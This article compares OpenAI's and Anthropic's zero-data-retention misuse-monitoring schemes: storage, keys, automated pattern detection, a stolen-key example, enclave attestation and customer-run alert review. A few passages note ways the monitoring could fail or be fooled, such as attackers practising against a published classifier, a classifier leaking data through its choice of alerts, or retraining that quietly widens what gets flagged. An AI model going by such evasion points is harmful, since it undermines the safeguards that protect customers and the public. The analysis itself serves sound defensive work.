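By December 2026, both systems were in use but neither was available to everyone. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on September 22. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that EFS entered a public beta for eligible customers on November 23. Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft's Foundry service was still to come. The 30-day rule remains the default for Anthropic's most capable models.

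While they wait for EFS, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic still checks each request individually and can withdraw the arrangement, for instance after misuse. But for nearly three months before the beta, it could not compare the content of these customers' requests over time, although it had said the models needed that check. It probably accepted this partly because it was losing customers to OpenAI.

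### How the two schemes work

Both schemes follow roughly the same steps:

1. The model answers a request, and a classifier checks that exchange by itself.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to cloud storage that the customer controls.
3. Automated software decrypts the stored exchanges, reads related ones together and looks for patterns.
4. If it finds one, it sends the customer an alert.
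5. The customer's own security staff look at the exchanges and work out what happened.

The details of OpenAI's version come from OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and from *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, in which the consultancy Convective summarises OpenAI's technical guide. The EFS column assumes the customer has turned on every privacy option.

| | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS |
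|---|---|---|
| Exchanges stored | Those that a classifier refers or a sampling rule picks | A rolling window of traffic |
| Keys | OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record if the customer uses its own key too | The customer's |
| Who runs the monitoring | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for models bought through their own services |
| What the developer's staff learn | The type and severity of the problem | What the customer reports back |
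| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| If the customer shares nothing | OpenAI can still act on the type and severity | Anthropic can still act on its checks of single requests |

OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy of the records themselves. The customer has to leave them in place for 30 days. A customer appealing a suspension can show OpenAI the relevant exchanges. Otherwise OpenAI has to decide without them, so an innocent customer has a good reason to share.

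The accounts are less clear about how much Anthropic learns. According to its announcement, the flags go directly to the customer, and Abdullahi adds that the customer's security team reports back to Anthropic. Neither explains what happens if the team doesn't report. The alerts, which Anthropic calls Safety Cases, contain no prompts or answers, so a company can pass them to its other security software without spreading confidential text.

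EFS offers customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options. If a business turns on only customer-held storage, Anthropic's staff might still review flagged conversations, so the business's own clients don't learn much from being told that it uses EFS.

Under either scheme, an intruder on the model server could still read requests as they arrive, as one could at NEAR AI. The schemes protect old conversations, because a thief or a court that wants them has to go to the customer. Convective points out that customers now have to look after up to 30 days of their own AI conversations. That copy would not exist under plain ZDR with no monitoring.

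ZDR also has exceptions that matter for agents. According to OpenAI, its hosted agent service isn't eligible, so a business that wants ZDR has to run the harness itself. Outside tools and services follow their own retention policies. The prompt cache may keep encrypted intermediate calculations on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

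### Twenty requests

Suppose someone steals a manufacturer's API key and uses it to send 20 requests in separate sessions over nine days. Each request is about a supplier's software, remote access or security products, and any one of them could have come from an honest engineer.

Suppose also that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that each request is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that the sender is an attacker after *n* requests are:

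odds = (1 / 9,999) × 1.5ⁿ

| Requests compared | Chance that the sender is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 6 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 25% |

A system that forgets each request gets the first result 20 times and has no reason to act.

Under EFS, all 20 exchanges are in the manufacturer's cloud account. The monitoring software analyzes them together and flags the key. A 25% chance is too low for an automatic ban but high enough for a person to review the exchanges. The manufacturer's security team opens the transcripts, finds that no employee wrote them, cancels the key and reports the theft to Anthropic.

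PSP stores only some of the exchanges. If the classifier refers four and the sampling rule adds two, the monitoring software has six to compare, and the chance rises only to about 0.1%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the classifier would tend to pick the most suspicious requests, and six of those could be more informative than 20 average ones. OpenAI could also have the classifier refer anything slightly unusual, but this would mean storing more exchanges. If the software does raise an alert, OpenAI learns that a key is involved in, say, a serious cyber-security problem and can suspend it, but the manufacturer has to find out that the key was stolen.

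A thief might also have keys from several companies. Both developers want to find patterns across accounts, but it is unclear from their announcements whether the software can combine different customers' records. If it can't, each company's alert would be based on only part of the evidence. Anthropic's original rule didn't have this limitation for data that Anthropic held.

Both systems would probably miss the employee who forges a hotel bill in Berlin. Anthropic's monitoring looks for serious misuse, such as work on cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. Monitoring for more offences would catch more people like this employee, but it would also flag many more private conversations.

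### Monitoring inside an enclave

Customers of both schemes have to trust the developer's claim that only software reads the stored exchanges. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements describe encryption and access rules, but not attestation. An enclave could provide better evidence. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without making human access routine. OpenAI is testing safety checks alongside Private Inference, its enclave service.

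One possible design would reuse the key release method that Microsoft recommends for protecting model weights. A key broker controlled by the customer would release the decryption key for the stored exchanges only to an approved monitoring program in an enclave. The program would read the exchanges, write a full alert for the customer and send the developer only a category and a severity.

Ordinary customer-held keys can already help detect misuse without reading the data. Anthropic says every operation it performs with a customer's key appears in the customer's cloud audit log. The log shows when Anthropic used the key, which might reveal unusually heavy use. Attestation would also show which program used it.

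The developer would want to keep the classifier secret, since attackers could practise evading a published copy. The developer could put the classifier inside a small public program that controls everything leaving the enclave. Customers could then verify that the developer receives only the agreed signal, even though they couldn't inspect the classifier.

With eight categories and four levels of severity, an alert can take 32 forms and carry five bits of information. A malicious classifier could in theory leak private data through its choice of alerts, but it would need 11 alerts to transmit one 16-digit number. A cap on the number of alerts would make this channel almost useless for stealing documents. A genuine alert can still reveal, for example, that a drug company is working on a dangerous virus.

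Attestation can't show what makes the classifier raise an alert. Customers would know that the same classifier was running as last week, but not whether it flags attackers, trade unionists or both. They could learn something by comparing their own alerts with the stored exchanges. An independent auditor could learn more by testing each version on agreed examples before customers approve it.

The signal could also expand over time to cover more kinds of conversation. If the developer added a ninth category, the public program and its measurement would change, and customers could refuse the new version. A retrained classifier that put new kinds of conversation into an old category would be harder to notice. Its fingerprint would change too, but developers have to retrain classifiers often as attackers adapt, so customers would get used to approving changes they can't interpret. A government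 that wanted to monitor something new would probably prefer retraining the classifier to adding a category.

Contracts already let providers widen their access to customer data in some cases. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) on particular models from particular customers. It can then keep their content on its servers, encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires it. It can also let staff read content that its classifiers have flagged if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises affected customers written notice in advance. These terms are useful against a dangerous customer, but they leave every customer's ZDR to OpenAI's discretion.

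The challenges Tetali lists for such designs include software updates, appeals, incidents and deciding where trust boundaries should lie. Appeals are difficult because the person deciding one normally wants to see the evidence. An enclave could release a flagged exchange if the customer and the developer both agreed, which would help an innocent customer, but a guilty one would refuse.

### Who checks the alerts

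In the example of the stolen key, three out of four alerts at the same level would concern honest users. A company that tests its clients' security would trigger them constantly. The customer can recognise these false alerts because it has the conversations. OpenAI's staff can't unless the customer shares those conversations, so OpenAI gets less of the feedback it needs to improve the classifier. Outside researchers would need alerts from many companies, which have little reason to publish them.

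Anthropic accepts that human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing up false alarms. But it says many customers want those reviewers to be their own employees, because laws and professional duties restrict who may see a legal file or a drug safety report. Having its own employees do the review makes sense for a bank.

The arrangement is worse for a company without a security team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Gogia similarly told CBINEWS that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it. If nobody opens an alert for two weeks, a thief with a stolen key can keep using it for those two weeks. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay for the storage and the staff.

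### When the customer is the offender

Both schemes work best when the customer is a victim or employs the culprit. A bank, for example, wants to know about a stolen key, an employee preparing a fraud or an agent that has started breaking into databases. But in several of Anthropic's 2026 cases, such as the surveillance platform in Mali, the account holder was responsible for the misuse. Under EFS, such an account holder would receive the alert and investigate its own misuse.

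The companies have partial protection against this. They choose which businesses are eligible, and a consultant in Bamako would probably not qualify. They still check single requests, and either company can end a customer's ZDR. OpenAI also has an advantage because it receives the type and severity of each problem whether or not the customer cooperates. But if it then wants to read the customer's flagged requests, the advance notice it has promised could warn the offender.

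Anthropic's old rule protected better against a dishonest business, because trained reviewers could read flagged conversations without asking the customer. EFS gives up some of that protection to keep sensitive data away from Anthropic. The tradeoff seems reasonable for large regulated companies that have their own investigators and face penalties for misconduct. It would be much riskier if Anthropic offered the same terms to anyone who can pay.

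### Users outside both schemes

Neither scheme is available to consumers. According to Axios, OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) controls don't apply to the free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, so people on those plans can't choose this form of monitoring instead of ordinary data retention.

Neither scheme covers someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. A company that hosts open-weight models could add similar monitoring, but a criminal running their own copy would leave it out.
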